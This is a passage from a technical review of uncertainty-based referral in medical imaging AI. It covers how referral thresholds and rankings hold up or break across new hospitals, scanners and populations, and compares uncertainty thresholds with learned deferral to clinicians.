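Van Amersfoort and colleagues show this with two clusters of points in a plane, one per class, and a grid of unrelated points around them. An unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a single line, and one of the unrelated points overlapped with the features of a class.

A further experiment tested models that place a Gaussian process on top of the features. A Gaussian process normally becomes less certain with distance from the training data, but here it can only measure distance between features. The models were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs, and tested on distinguishing those photographs from SVHN, a collection of house numbers. One model without a constraint on its features had an AUC of 0.498, no better than chance, although it classified 93.6% of the familiar photographs correctly. Adding the constraint raised its AUC to 0.959 and a second model's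 from 0.876 to 0.958.

The constraint, known as bi-Lipschitz, keeps distances between features roughly in line with distances between inputs:

$$L_1\|x-x'\|\le\|h(x)-h(x')\|\le L_2\|x-x'\|$$

The lower bound $L_1$ prevents different inputs from receiving identical features, and the upper bound $L_2$ prevents tiny changes in the input from causing large jumps in the features. However, the constrained and unconstrained models also had different network architectures, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the constraint. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) did find that bi-Lipschitz constraints reduced feature collapse in its tests, but it attributes most of the effect to residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Also training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse.

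Dropout in every layer makes the features vary from pass to pass, so it may reveal differences that dropout in only the last layers cannot. But all passes share the same trained weights, so they may all lose a detail that was not useful in training. Leibig and colleagues used dropout throughout the network and still found that sensitivity to unfamiliar images was "task dependent".

### Broken rankings and misplaced thresholds

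Unfamiliar data can make referral less effective by changing the order of the uncertainty scores or by raising or lowering them all together. The table below extends the earlier hypothetical example of 100 errors on 1,000 images. The number of errors is the same in every row, and the clinic refers every image with a score above 0.2.

| Invented case | Images referred | Errors among them | Accuracy on retained images |
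|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 200 | 60 | 95.0% |
| New images, ranking broken | 200 | 10 | 88.8% |
| New images, same ranking, all scores halved | 10 | 6 | 90.5% |
| New images, same ranking, all scores doubled | 700 | 95 | 98.3% |

When wrong predictions tend to receive lower uncertainty than correct ones, referral reduces accuracy on the retained images below the 90% that the network reaches without referral. Rescaling the uncertainty scores can't fix this.

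When the scores are halved, the doubtful images still have the highest scores, but almost none of them reach the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would refer the original 200 images again and restore 95% accuracy. Doubling the scores gives the best accuracy in the table, but only because clinicians have to read 700 images.

A clinic can notice a misplaced uncertainty threshold without knowing any diagnoses, because the referral rate changes, for example from 20% to 1% or 70%. If the uncertainty scores no longer rank likely errors highest, the rate can stay at 20%, so the clinic has to check some of the cases the model didn't refer to find the problem. A changed referral rate doesn't always call for a new threshold. If the new patients are harder to diagnose, more of them should go to clinicians.

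*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) shows that a threshold can be badly placed even without a new camera or hospital. The task was to outline blood vessels in retinal photographs and refer doubtful pixels. With Monte Carlo dropout, applying one threshold to all images referred 33.4% of pixels and lowered the error rate on the rest by 26.5%. Referring the most uncertain 25% of pixels in each image lowered the error rate by 42.4%. Both methods used the same uncertainty scores, but the single threshold referred too few pixels in easy images and too many in hard ones.

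### Added noise and blur

Maganti also degraded the test photographs. The mild version added slight noise and blur, and the strong version added more of both and cut the resolution by a factor of four. The last column applies to the rule that refers a fixed share of each image.

| Photographs | Dice score | AUC of uncertainty for finding errors | Reduction in error rate through referral |
|---|---|---|---|
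| Clean | 0.764 | 0.765 | 45.6% |
| Mild noise and blur | 0.517 | 0.648 | 7.9% |
| Strong noise and blur, lower resolution | 0.186 | 0.655 | 25.0% |

The uncertainty score's AUC lost about 42% of its margin above 0.5, the level at which it is useless. The entire loss occurred under mild degradation, when the outlines were still partly usable. Maganti concludes from a 75% fall in the Dice score and a 14% fall in the AUC that uncertainty degrades more slowly than segmentation, but the 14% figure understates the AUC's loss because it is measured from 0 rather than 0.5.

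The failure was in how the uncertainty scores ranked pixels. The rule referred the same share of every image, so higher or lower scores overall could not change the number of referrals. When it referred 25% of pixels, as in the main experiment, the referred pixels contained about 59% of the errors on clean photographs and 31% on mildly degraded ones, not much more than the 25% expected from random referral.

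Maganti applied dropout only just before the final layer, which may have contributed because all 30 passes worked with nearly the same features. If blur had removed a thin vessel from those features, every pass could classify it as background. Maganti describes such errors, in which a vessel pixel receives probabilities between, for example, 0.03 and 0.08 across the passes. These probabilities vary so little that a referral rule based on uncertainty is unlikely to catch the error.

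The exact figures should be treated with caution because the study is a single-author preprint with only 20 test photographs. Its AUC for dropout on clean photographs is 0.722 in the main comparison but 0.838 in a test of how many passes are needed, a gap as large as the fall caused by noise and blur. On two other collections of retinal photographs, the Dice score fell from 0.791 to about 0.73, but the AUC for finding errors changed little, from 0.850 to 0.846 and 0.835. Ordinary differences between collections can thus lower this AUC less than mild artificial blur does.

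Maganti recommends checking the AUC on a small labelled sample at each new site and flagging whole images instead of pixels if the AUC falls below about 0.70. This check is sensible because it can reveal a broken ranking that the referral rate would not. The 0.70 limit is harder to justify because it is only just below the 0.722 that dropout reached on clean photographs.

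## Referral at new hospitals, on new scanners and in new populations

When a hospital installs a network trained elsewhere, its cameras, patients and graders may all differ from those behind the training data, a combination that artificial blur can't reproduce. Several research groups have therefore trained networks on images from one source and simulated referral on images from another. Some ranked the new images by uncertainty and referred a fixed share, which tests only the ranking. Others set an uncertainty threshold beforehand, which also tests whether that threshold still refers a sensible number of cases.

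### Severe disease left out of training

Band and colleagues designed their retinal benchmark, RETINA, around two such changes. They compared a deterministic network with Monte Carlo dropout, four other kinds of variational inference, and ensembles of three networks of each type. The networks were about ten times as large as those in Filos and colleagues' earlier benchmark. Each sampling method used five passes per network and ranked images by predictive entropy.

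In the "severity shift", the training photographs showed moderate disease at worst, and the 3,524 test photographs all showed severe or proliferative disease. Because every test image was diseased, accuracy is the same as sensitivity. Accuracy rose steadily as more images were referred to a clinician. Dropout reached 100% with about half of the images referred, while the deterministic network needed a referral rate nearly 20 percentage points higher. The other variational methods did worse than the deterministic network. Mean-field variational inference assigned low uncertainty to many of the severe cases it misclassified.

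The ranking held under this change, but the test was fairly easy. Severe disease mostly shows stronger versions of the signs of moderate disease, so these unfamiliar images tend to be farther from the class boundary on the correct side, where rising confidence does no harm. Band and colleagues also sorted the severe images separately. These images make up less than 5% of the full collection, and a clinic with one threshold for all patients can't choose how many of them it refers. If it refers 20% of all patients, that could include most of the severe cases or very few.

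### From American to Indian photographs

For the "country shift", Band and colleagues trained on the American photographs from the Kaggle competition and tested on 2,929 photographs from APTOS, the Indian collection. The table shows results on the Indian images, in percent, with none, 50% and 70% of the images referred. The last column is calculated from the accuracies and would show 50% of the errors if referral were random.

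| Method | AUC on retained cases | Accuracy on retained cases | Share of errors in the referred half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic network | 92.2 → 80.1 → 55.4 | 86.2 → 87.6 → 85.4 | 55% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.0 → 87.4 → 65.3 | 86.8 → 88.1 → 88.2 | 55% |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 94.1 → 86.8 → 62.3 | 87.6 → 88.0 → 87.7 | 52% |
| Deep ensemble | 94.2 → 91.2 → 67.4 | 87.5 → 92.4 → 90.1 | 70% |
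| Mean-field variational inference | 91.4 → 93.8 → 93.0 | 84.1 → 92.1 → 92.7 | 75% |

Dropout's uncertainty ranked errors only slightly better than chance on the Indian images. The most uncertain half contained 55% of its errors, compared with 86% on the American test images, and a random ranking would give 50%. After the most uncertain 70% of the Indian images were referred, dropout still got about 100 of the remaining 880 wrong, although these were the images it was least uncertain about. For the deterministic network, referring 70% left accuracy slightly lower than with no referral, though the difference is within the margin of error.

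Band and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty estimates of most methods were no better than random referral on the Indian images. That is about right for dropout and the deterministic network, but too harsh for the deep ensemble, whose accuracy on the retained cases rose by five points at 50% referral while its AUC fell. AUC can fall just because referral changes the mix of remaining patients. They attribute the drop at high referral rates, in their appendix, to networks having to refer cases on which they are confident and correct. This can't be the whole explanation, because dropout's AUC on American images kept rising, to 97.4% with 70% referred. Confident errors that were not referred probably contributed more to the drop on the Indian images.

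A hospital that ran only the usual tests of diagnostic performance would have approved the network and then relied on referral that hardly worked on the Indian images. Before referral, dropout had a higher AUC on these images (94.0%) than on the American ones (91.4%). Essentially every method met the NHS screening standard on the Indian images, but only the dropout variants met it on the American ones.

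Choosing the method by its results on American data would not have helped either. The ensemble of dropout networks was the best on American images at every referral rate but among the worst on Indian images. Mean-field variational inference had one of the lowest AUCs on American images, yet it held up best of the single networks on Indian ones. But it was also among the methods that made confident errors on severe disease, and in the benchmark by Filos and colleagues it had been the weakest of the sampling methods on the same Indian collection. Luck in training also affects the results, and the deep ensemble's AUC at 70% referral had a margin of 7.3 points. This one table is therefore too little evidence for choosing mean-field variational inference at a new hospital.

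### A pretrained encoder moved to another collection

In *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a single-author study from July 2026, Karim Mardhani froze the pretrained RETFound network, used it to turn each photograph into 1,024 features, and trained only small final layers, or heads, on those features. The head that missed no disease among the roughly 80% of APTOS cases retained approximates a Gaussian process on these features.

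Mardhani then applied the same head, without retraining, to DDR, another public collection of retinal photographs. The head's AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.583, not far above chance, and it missed 616 of about 844 diseased eyes. The table shows the effect of referring the most uncertain 20% of DDR images. The second row is for a variational head trained on DDR itself.

| Head and score | Misses, before → after | False alarms, before → after | Share of all errors referred |
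|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on APTOS, entropy | 616 → 519 | 137 → 59 | 23% |
| Trained on DDR, entropy | 129 → 72 | 307 → 194 | 39% |

Random referral of 20% would have left about 493 misses, so entropy did worse than chance at finding the errors that matter most, although it did find false alarms. With the variance of the output as the score, 478 misses remained, slightly fewer than with random referral, but only 4 of the 137 false alarms went to a clinician. Moving the cut-off for calling an eye diseased didn't solve the problem, since the setting with only 10 misses produced 1,018 false alarms among roughly 1,034 healthy eyes. This ranking failure is more basic than the one in RETINA because here the diagnosis itself had stopped working.

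The head trained on DDR found about twice as many errors as random referral would, much like dropout in the first large retinal test. The frozen features therefore contained usable information about DDR images, and the problem was how the APTOS head, trained on only 2,930 images, had learned to use them. Mardhani transferred no other head, so the results don't show whether an ordinary softmax head would have failed just as badly. An AUC of 0.583 is so much worse than the American-to-Indian results that the two sets of images may have been prepared differently.

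The DDR counts add up to 1,878, which is the number of validation images; the test set has 1,879. If Mardhani also used validation images to pick the most sensitive version of each head, the figures for heads tested on their own collection somewhat overstate performance, including the good APTOS result, which comes from only 366 images.

### Lung cancer slides with thresholds fixed in training

The most encouraging results come from pathology. Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, trained dropout networks to distinguish two kinds of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. They used 941 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of material from many hospitals. They criticise earlier pathology studies for choosing thresholds after seeing the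 validation data's uncertainty scores.

Their procedure sets two thresholds, both by cross-validation within the training data.

1. Run each tile of a slide through the network 30 times with dropout on, and take the standard deviation as the tile's uncertainty.
2. Find the tile threshold $\theta$ that best separates right from wrong answers, and discard the tiles above it.
3. Average the uncertainty of the remaining tiles to get a score for the slide.
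4. Find a slide threshold in the same way, and treat slides above it as low-confidence.

"Best" means the highest value of Youden's index,

$$J(\theta)=P(u>\theta\mid\text{wrong})-P(u>\theta\mid\text{right})$$

where $u$ is the uncertainty. The index is 1 if the threshold separates the two groups perfectly and 0 if it is useless. It ignores costs, so a clinic that fears errors more than extra work would want a lower threshold than the one it picks.

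With both thresholds fixed, Dolezal and colleagues tested the networks on two outside collections. On one that combined several institutions, an ordinary network was 85.3% accurate, and the dropout network was 97.5% accurate on the patients it kept. On 190 cancers from the Mayo Clinic, the ordinary network was 94.1% accurate and the dropout network was 100% accurate on the patients it kept. Depending on the number of training slides, coverage ranged from 66% to 100% in the multi-institution collection and from 71% to 95% at Mayo.

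These comparisons involve two different networks, so better classification may account for part of the gain. If the dropout network made as many errors before referral as the ordinary one, at least 85% of its errors in the multi-institution collection were among the patients it referred. At Mayo, the threshold was probably stricter than necessary, because the network still separated the two cancers well among the slides it rejected (AUC 0.94).

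Dolezal and colleagues then tested the lung network on cancers from other organs. Its training data included no breast or colon tissue, but adenocarcinomas and squamous cell carcinomas share visible features across many organs.

| Slides from other organs | Ordinary network, all slides | Share retained by the dropout network | Accuracy on retained slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 squamous cell cancers | 98.6% | 66.0% | 99.8% |
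| 2,456 adenocarcinomas | 76.3% | 59.4% | 95.2% |
| 4,015 tumours of neither type | No correct answer possible | 21.5% | 0% |

Both the ranking and the threshold worked on the first two groups. Coverage fell from about 82% in cross-validation to around 60%, as a clinic would want when the tissue is unfamiliar. On tumours for which neither answer could be right, the network withheld a diagnosis in nearly four in five cases, but it still gave a confident diagnosis in 862. A laboratory that might give the network the wrong kind of tumour would need a separate check.

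Even on familiar data, the method's high-confidence predictions were no better than an ordinary network's when one cancer type was ten times as common as the other in the dataset. This is a concern for screening, where disease is often similarly rare.

### Less favourable results on other slides

The lymphoma study by Syrykh and colleagues includes a failure of both kinds. They deliberately trained the network on a biased set, so that the external slides differed from anything it had learned. A threshold that rejected 10% of the internal slides then rejected 50% of the external ones. Accuracy on the remaining external slides was 63–69%, the same as on the whole external set.

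A laboratory could still use the jump from 10% to 50% as a sign that its slides had changed. Syrykh and colleagues therefore think dropout variance could be useful before a system is deployed. They also expect training on slides from several centres to make adaptation easier.

*Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology* compares dropout, deep ensembles and test-time augmentation. Dropout was the least suitable for finding errors. Ensembles did best, though often by a negligible margin over augmentation, and the study calls the benefit of any of them over plain softmax probability "quite limited". *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) trained networks on one of two CAMELYON slide collections and tested them on the other, with a threshold tuned on validation slides. Ensemble entropy still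 picked out likely errors, but the uncertainty of a single network may not have been enough.

These results fit badly with dropout's success on lung cancer. The difference may be partly due to how Dolezal and colleagues score a slide. They discard the uncertain tiles and average over the many that remain, so noise in one tile's score matters little. This is a guess, because none of these studies tested dropout, an ensemble and softmax confidence with the same tile-combining procedure on the same external slides.

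### Thyroid ultrasound and a threshold that referred almost everyone

In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) tested a complete decision rule on images from a new source. They trained a deep ensemble of five networks on 5,000 ultrasound images of thyroid nodules. The rule sends an image to a radiologist if the networks' mutual information is above a threshold. For the other images, it suggests no biopsy when the probability of cancer is low, recommends a biopsy when the probability is high, and sends anything in between to the radiologist. The researchers set the cut-offs so that at least 95% of biopsy recommendations in the development data would be for malignant nodules.

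The system was then tested unchanged on 614 images from another collection. The gate should have let through 50% of the images but let through only 20.5%. After the probability cut-offs were applied, 83.7% of all images went to a radiologist. Of the 94 biopsy recommendations, only 72 (76.6%) were for malignant nodules. The system suggested skipping the biopsy for only six images, none of which showed a malignant nodule.

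The threshold clearly failed, and loosening the gate made the remaining advice worse, so the failure was less safe than the extra work for radiologists might suggest. With a gate meant to pass 80% of images, radiologists would have reviewed 63.0%, and only 62.4% of the biopsy recommendations would have been for malignant nodules. The ensemble was wrong on 37% of the images it kept, compared with 33% of all images when none were referred and the cut-off was a probability of 0.5. The rule had kept mostly nodules that the ensemble called malignant, and false alarms were the ensemble's main problem in the new collection.

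Part of the fall in precision has nothing to do with the network. In the development collection 71.5% of nodules were malignant, compared with 38.4% in the new one, so false alarms had more chances to occur. On the original images, the rule with the 80% gate recommended a biopsy for 79.8% of malignant nodules and 10.4% of benign ones. With those rates and the new mix of patients, precision would be

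$$\frac{0.798\times0.384}{0.798\times0.384+0.104\times0.616}\approx 0.83$$

The change in prevalence therefore accounts for a drop from 95% to 83%. The rest of the drop, to 62%, came from the ensemble detecting fewer cancers (58%) and producing more false alarms (22%). A hospital that knew its share of malignant nodules could correct for the change in prevalence, but correcting the ensemble's additional errors would take retraining or at least new calibration. The researchers also cropped the nodules differently across the collections, so some of the drop may come from image preparation that a hospital could standardise.

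Even on the original collection, a score based on softmax confidence did better than mutual information. Sadib and colleagues measured an area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, of 0.031 for the softmax score and 0.045 for mutual information. They kept mutual information as their main score because they were studying disagreement between networks.

### Unfamiliar images that the network gets right

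An uncertainty score can be useful for detecting images from a new scanner but poor for choosing which of them to refer. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) studied this with fetal ultrasound in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*. Their main networks classified images as showing the fetal abdomen, brain, femur or thorax. They tested eight uncertainty methods, including dropout, on images from a second site and on African images from less advanced scanners. With every method, accuracy was lower at the second site than at the home site, and lower still on the African images.

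Wong and colleagues also computed uncertainty from networks trained for different tasks, such as identifying the scanner that produced an image. These scanner networks were the best at recognising images from the other sites. But when the researchers used the scanner networks' uncertainty to decide which images the main network should leave unanswered, accuracy on the rest was generally lower than with the main network's own uncertainty.

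The likely reason is that a different scanner need not cause an error. A clear image of a femur from a cheap machine is easier to recognise than a blurred one from an expensive machine. Referring every image that looks unfamiliar would send the clear one to a clinician and might not refer the blurred one. Wong and colleagues recommend choosing a score by how well it detects unfamiliar images if the aim is to monitor a system, and by accuracy on retained cases if the aim is referral. A hospital probably needs both monitoring and referral.

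### Gaps between groups of patients

Referral can widen accuracy gaps between groups when the ranking works better for one group than for another. The RETINA figures illustrate this for a hypothetical clinic that serves both populations and refers half of each.

| Method | Error rate without referral, American / Indian | Error rate with 50% referred, American / Indian |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 9.1% / 13.2% | 2.6% / 11.9% |
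| Deterministic network | 11.4% / 13.8% | 4.1% / 12.4% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 14.3% / 15.9% | 5.5% / 7.9% |

With dropout, the error rate for Indian images was 1.5 times the American rate before referral and 4.6 times the American rate afterwards. Clinicians would have spent the same share of their time on both groups, but nearly all of the benefit would have gone to the American group. If nine in ten patients came from that group, overall accuracy on retained cases would rise from 90.5% to 96.5%, and referral would look successful. The two collections also differ in cameras and graders, so these figures don't measure bias between patients in one clinic, but the same arithmetic would apply there.

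Referral can also narrow the accuracy gap between groups. In Dolezal and colleagues' tests on other organs, the ordinary network was 22 points less accurate on adenocarcinomas than on squamous cell cancers, but the gap was less than 5 points on the retained slides. Most of the difficult slides were adenocarcinomas, and the uncertainty score identified them for referral. A clinic can't know whether referral will widen or narrow the gap unless it measures errors on retained cases separately for each group. It should also compare referral rates, because a single threshold may send far more patients from one group to a clinician.

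### What separates the successes from the failures

The choice of method does not explain the pattern, because dropout did very well on lung cancer slides from new hospitals and on severe retinal disease but badly on photographs from India and on lymphoma slides. Referral works well only if the model diagnoses well at the new site, as the transfer to DDR shows, but RETINA shows that accurate diagnosis isn't enough.

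Varied training data probably helps. The lung network was trained on slides prepared in many hospitals, whereas the lymphoma network in the biased test was not. But the Kaggle photographs also came from many American clinics and a range of cameras, and dropout still failed on the Indian photographs.

A more promising explanation is that referral keeps working at a new site when most errors there are still borderline cases, and fails when the move itself creates the errors. Two pathologists reviewed the lung network's most and least certain tiles in one slide from outside. Nearly all of the most certain tiles showed unmistakable adenocarcinoma, while most of the least certain ones lacked the gland-like structures typical of it. A tile without those structures is ambiguous in any laboratory, so a score that detects this kind of ambiguity can keep working elsewhere. But if a new camera makes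 healthy tissue look like a clear example of disease, the network may misclassify it with low uncertainty. The evidence fits this explanation, but none of these studies set out to test it. A study could do so by having local experts grade how ambiguous the confident errors are.

### Local data for a new threshold

What a hospital has to collect depends on what it wants to fix. Restoring the referral rate takes no diagnoses at all. The software scores a few hundred recent local images, and the hospital sets the threshold at, say, the 80th percentile of those scores. With $n$ images and a target referral rate $q$, the standard error of the resulting rate is about

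$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

which for 20% and 400 images is 2 points, so the true rate should be between about 16% and 24%. This would have cured the overload in the thyroid study but not the poor advice on the nodules that got through.

Checking the ranking requires labelled images, including some that the network would keep rather than refer. The number of errors among them matters more than the number of images. Suppose 400 local images contain 40 errors, and the score's estimated AUC for detecting errors is 0.72, plus or minus about 0.09. That sample is large enough to rule out a useless score, but too small to tell whether the AUC has fallen from 0.72 to 0.65.

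Estimating the rate of missed disease takes the most data because disease is rare. If a network misses none of 60 diseased patients among its retained cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5%. Where one patient in ten has the disease, as in the Finnish hospital data, finding 60 takes at least 600 retained patients. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 3,000 retained patients.

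Probability cut-offs are harder to set than a referral rate. Sadib and colleagues repeated their procedure five times within the original collection, each time setting aside 400 images to choose the cut-offs. The cut-off for recommending a biopsy ranged from 0.55 to 0.92, and the one for advising against it ranged from 0.01 to 0.38. The share of images sent to a radiologist varied from 22.9% to 39.3%, even though the images all came from the same source. The researchers had too few images with a low probability of cancer to set the lower cut-off reliably, so a hospital should check how many such images it has before trusting that cut-off, even if its total sample is large.

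Local images can also guide the choice of network. Band and colleagues set aside 733 Indian photographs for this purpose and chose training settings by retained accuracy on a balanced mix of American and Indian images. Tuning this way significantly affected the areas under the referral curves and calibration. A hospital that does this needs another labelled set for the final check, because the chosen settings will look better on the images used to choose them than on new ones.

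## Uncertainty thresholds compared with learned deferral

An uncertainty threshold selects the cases that are hard for the machine, regardless of whether the clinician who receives them will do any better. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of melanomas without pigment. A network may recognise these so poorly that it passes every suspected case to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the network's uncertain answer would have served the patient better. The paper's alternative, learned deferral, uses records of both human and machine errors to train the rule that assigns each case to the network or the doctor.

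### Two rules applied to the same photographs

Chow's rule uses the same referral cost $c$ for every case, while the learned rule compares the network with the human. Let $p_{\max}(x)$ be the probability of the network's chosen class and $h(x)$ the probability that a clinician gets case $x$ right:

$$\text{Chow: refer if } 1-p_{\max}(x)>c\qquad\qquad\text{Learned: refer if } h(x)\ge p_{\max}(x)$$

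Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the learned rule gives the fewest errors overall if both probabilities are correct. That rule doesn't account for the clinician's time, but *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) allows a penalty for each consultation. If this penalty is a fraction $\beta$ of the penalty for an error, the rule is to refer when $h(x)-p_{\max}(x)$ exceeds $\beta$.

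Suppose a network assigns a confidence of 0.8 to its predictions on two kinds of retinal photograph. The first kind has a reflection that confuses the network but not clinicians, who classify 95% of these photographs correctly. The second kind shows a single red dot that could be early disease or dirt on the lens, and clinicians classify only 65% correctly. Chow's rule can't distinguish the two kinds, so it refers both when $c=0.1$ and neither when $c=0.3$. The table gives the results for 100 photographs of each kind.

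| Rule | Photographs referred | Correct final answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold that keeps both kinds | 0 | 160 |
| Threshold that refers both kinds | 200 | 160 |
| Learned rule | 100 | 175 |

The gain disappears if clinicians are equally accurate on every case, because $1-h(x)$ is then a constant, like $c$. Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent under that condition. Learned deferral is therefore worthwhile only if clinicians' accuracy varies among cases that are equally hard for the network and software can predict that variation.

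### Training a network to defer

Madras and colleagues train a network to produce both a prediction and a decision $s_i$, which is 1 if it passes case $i$ on and 0 if it doesn't. The loss counts whoever decides:

$$\sum_i\Big[(1-s_i)\,\ell(y_i,\text{network}_i)+s_i\,\ell(y_i,\text{human}_i)\Big]$$

where $\ell$ measures the error of an answer and $y_i$ is the truth. Replacing the human's loss with a constant gives ordinary rejection.

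They found real decision data hard to obtain, so they simulated the human with a second network that had extra information. They used one dataset on reoffending by criminal defendants and another on the health of insured patients. In the most relevant test, they reversed the simulated human's answers with 30% probability for one group, either younger defendants or male patients. The network that had learned to defer deferred fewer cases from that group and more from the reliable one, and the combined accuracy was higher than with ordinary rejection at every deferral rate. They point out that a pair of thresholds on a finished network's output could not have adapted in this way, because the output doesn't indicate which group a case belongs to.

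An appendix also describes a variational network whose uncertainty score depends on how far the average prediction is from 0.5 relative to its spread across samples, but the rule is again a plain threshold. Sampling weights can at best improve the estimate of the machine's error, and it adds no information about the human's error.

Mozannar and Sontag simplified the training. They add one output to an ordinary classifier, for "defer", and apply the softmax to all outputs together. With $q_k$ for the resulting probability of class $k$, $q_\perp$ for that of deferral, $y$ for the correct class and $m$ for the human's recorded answer, the loss for one case is

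$$L=-\log q_y-\mathbb 1[m=y]\,\log q_\perp$$

If the human was wrong, only the first term remains, and the network trains as usual. If the human was right, the loss pulls the network towards the correct diagnosis and towards deferral at once. The balance depends on how often each is right on similar cases. At the minimum,

$$q_k=\frac{p_k}{1+h},\qquad q_\perp=\frac{h}{1+h}$$

where $p_k$ is the true probability of class $k$. For the photographs with a reflection, the favoured diagnosis gets $0.8/1.95=0.41$ and deferral gets $0.95/1.95=0.49$, so the network defers. For those with the red dot, the values are 0.48 and 0.39, so it answers.

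Under this guarantee, which researchers call consistency, minimising the loss gives the best possible classifier and deferral rule if data are unlimited and the network can represent any function. The guarantee does not apply to a small network or a small dataset. It also covers only deferral to the people whose decisions are in the training records, not to whoever is on duty later.

The most useful test for medicine used CheXpert, a collection of over 224,000 chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist. In the main version, the radiologist was always right if the X-ray showed a support device and right 70% of the time otherwise. Mozannar and Sontag compared their method with a threshold on softmax confidence and with a pair of separately trained models that estimate the network's and the radiologist's accuracy. For all five findings, such as an enlarged heart, their method did best at every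 coverage and the plain threshold did worst. Their method's best combined AUC for the network and radiologist was 0.016 to 0.043 higher than that of the separate models.

Only part of this gain came from knowing the radiologist's strengths. When they made the radiologist 70% accurate on every X-ray, leaving nothing to learn about the human, their method still beat the threshold by about 0.011 in AUC, averaged over coverages and findings. When the radiologist's accuracy varied, the lead was roughly 0.031. So perhaps a third of the lead came from something else, such as the way they trained the classifier. A support device is also easy to spot, and real radiologists' strengths may not follow such a visible cue.

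A further experiment used answers from real people, though they were labelling everyday photographs. An average annotator was right on 95.2% of the images. Learned deferral reached 96.3% by sending 48% of the images to the annotator, while the separate models reached 95.1% by sending 21%. Learned deferral therefore needed about 23 extra referrals for each error it prevented, which could be worthwhile for cancer but not for most other purposes.

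### Predicting where doctors disagree

To apply the learned rule, software has to estimate which cases clinicians find hard. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, did this for retinal photographs, most of which had one to three doctors' grades. More than 20% of the images had grades on both sides of the line for referable disease. They measured disagreement as the probability that two grades drawn at random differ:

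$$U=1-\sum_k \hat p_k^{\,2}$$

where $\hat p_k$ is the share of doctors who chose grade $k$. If two of three doctors say "mild" and one says "moderate", $U$ is $1-(4/9+1/9)=0.44$.

Raghu and colleagues trained a network to predict directly whether disagreement between doctors would be high. They prove that the more obvious approach, training a classifier on the grades and computing $U$ from its output probabilities, overestimates disagreement when doctors have information that the network lacks. For example, an image may fit two diagnoses equally well while the patient's history always shows which one is correct. The classifier gives each diagnosis a probability of 0.5, which suggests maximum disagreement, even though the doctors all agree. Such a patient is ideal for referral because doctors can make a diagnosis that is uncertain from the image alone.

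In practice the improvement was small. Direct prediction detected high disagreement with an AUC of 0.781, compared with 0.766 for the best classifier-based score and 0.734 for the basic one. A second test used images whose grade three doctors had agreed on after discussion. Direct prediction identified the images where the majority of individual doctors differed from the agreed grade with an AUC of up to 0.810, compared with at most 0.790 for the classifiers.

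These scores are for choosing patients who need a second doctor, not for deciding whether to replace the machine with one doctor. A high score is, if anything, a reason to expect a single clinician to be less accurate. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) argue that good automation depends on estimating both the algorithm's and the human's error for each case.

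### Learning from a finished model's scores

Hospitals usually buy a diagnostic network that they can't retrain. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed CoDoC for this situation (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, 2022; a version appeared in Nature Medicine in 2023). For each past case, CoDoC needs only the network's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. It estimates how scores are distributed within each of four groups: diseased or healthy patients whom clinicians either recalled or cleared.

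Take a score $z$ high enough for the network to call the patient diseased. Passing the case on helps if the patient is healthy and the clinician clears them, and it does harm if the patient is diseased and the clinician clears them. With weight $\lambda$ on sensitivity and $1-\lambda$ on specificity, CoDoC should defer when

$$(1-\lambda)\,f(z,\text{cleared}\mid\text{healthy})>\lambda\,f(z,\text{cleared}\mid\text{diseased})$$

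where $f$ is the estimated density. For low scores, the same comparison applies to patients whom clinicians recall.

Dvijotham and colleagues object to simply searching for the best pair of thresholds, because with a small dataset, many pairs often perform equally well on past cases but differently on new ones. CoDoC smooths the four distributions so that the comparison gives a definite answer. This matters for the UK data used to fit the rule, because only 243 of the 12,169 mammograms came from women with cancer.

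CoDoC was tested on data from 25,856 women in the UK screening programme, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. Two radiologists read each mammogram in this programme, and a third opinion can settle disagreements.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Network alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
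| CoDoC with first reader, set for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The last row is the strongest result because it beats ordinary double reading on both measures and needs about 1.4 fewer human readings per woman. The abstract gives a 25% reduction in false positives, but the specificities in the table imply about 20%. Dvijotham and colleagues also describe CoDoC with a single reader as more accurate than double reading, at 15% of one reader's workload. That claim needs more caution, because the setting with that workload had a sensitivity of 64.4% and so found about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers than double reading did. It counted as "non-inferior" because they allowed a margin of five percentage points.

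For tuberculosis screening, CoDoC improved specificity with three of five commercial networks. With the other two, no deferral rule based on the score could have made a significant difference. On an American mammography dataset, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, though the test set contained only about 30 cancers. All of these results come from simulations with stored readings, and Google DeepMind (2023) calls the medical settings hypothetical.

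### Two thresholds on a mammogram's score

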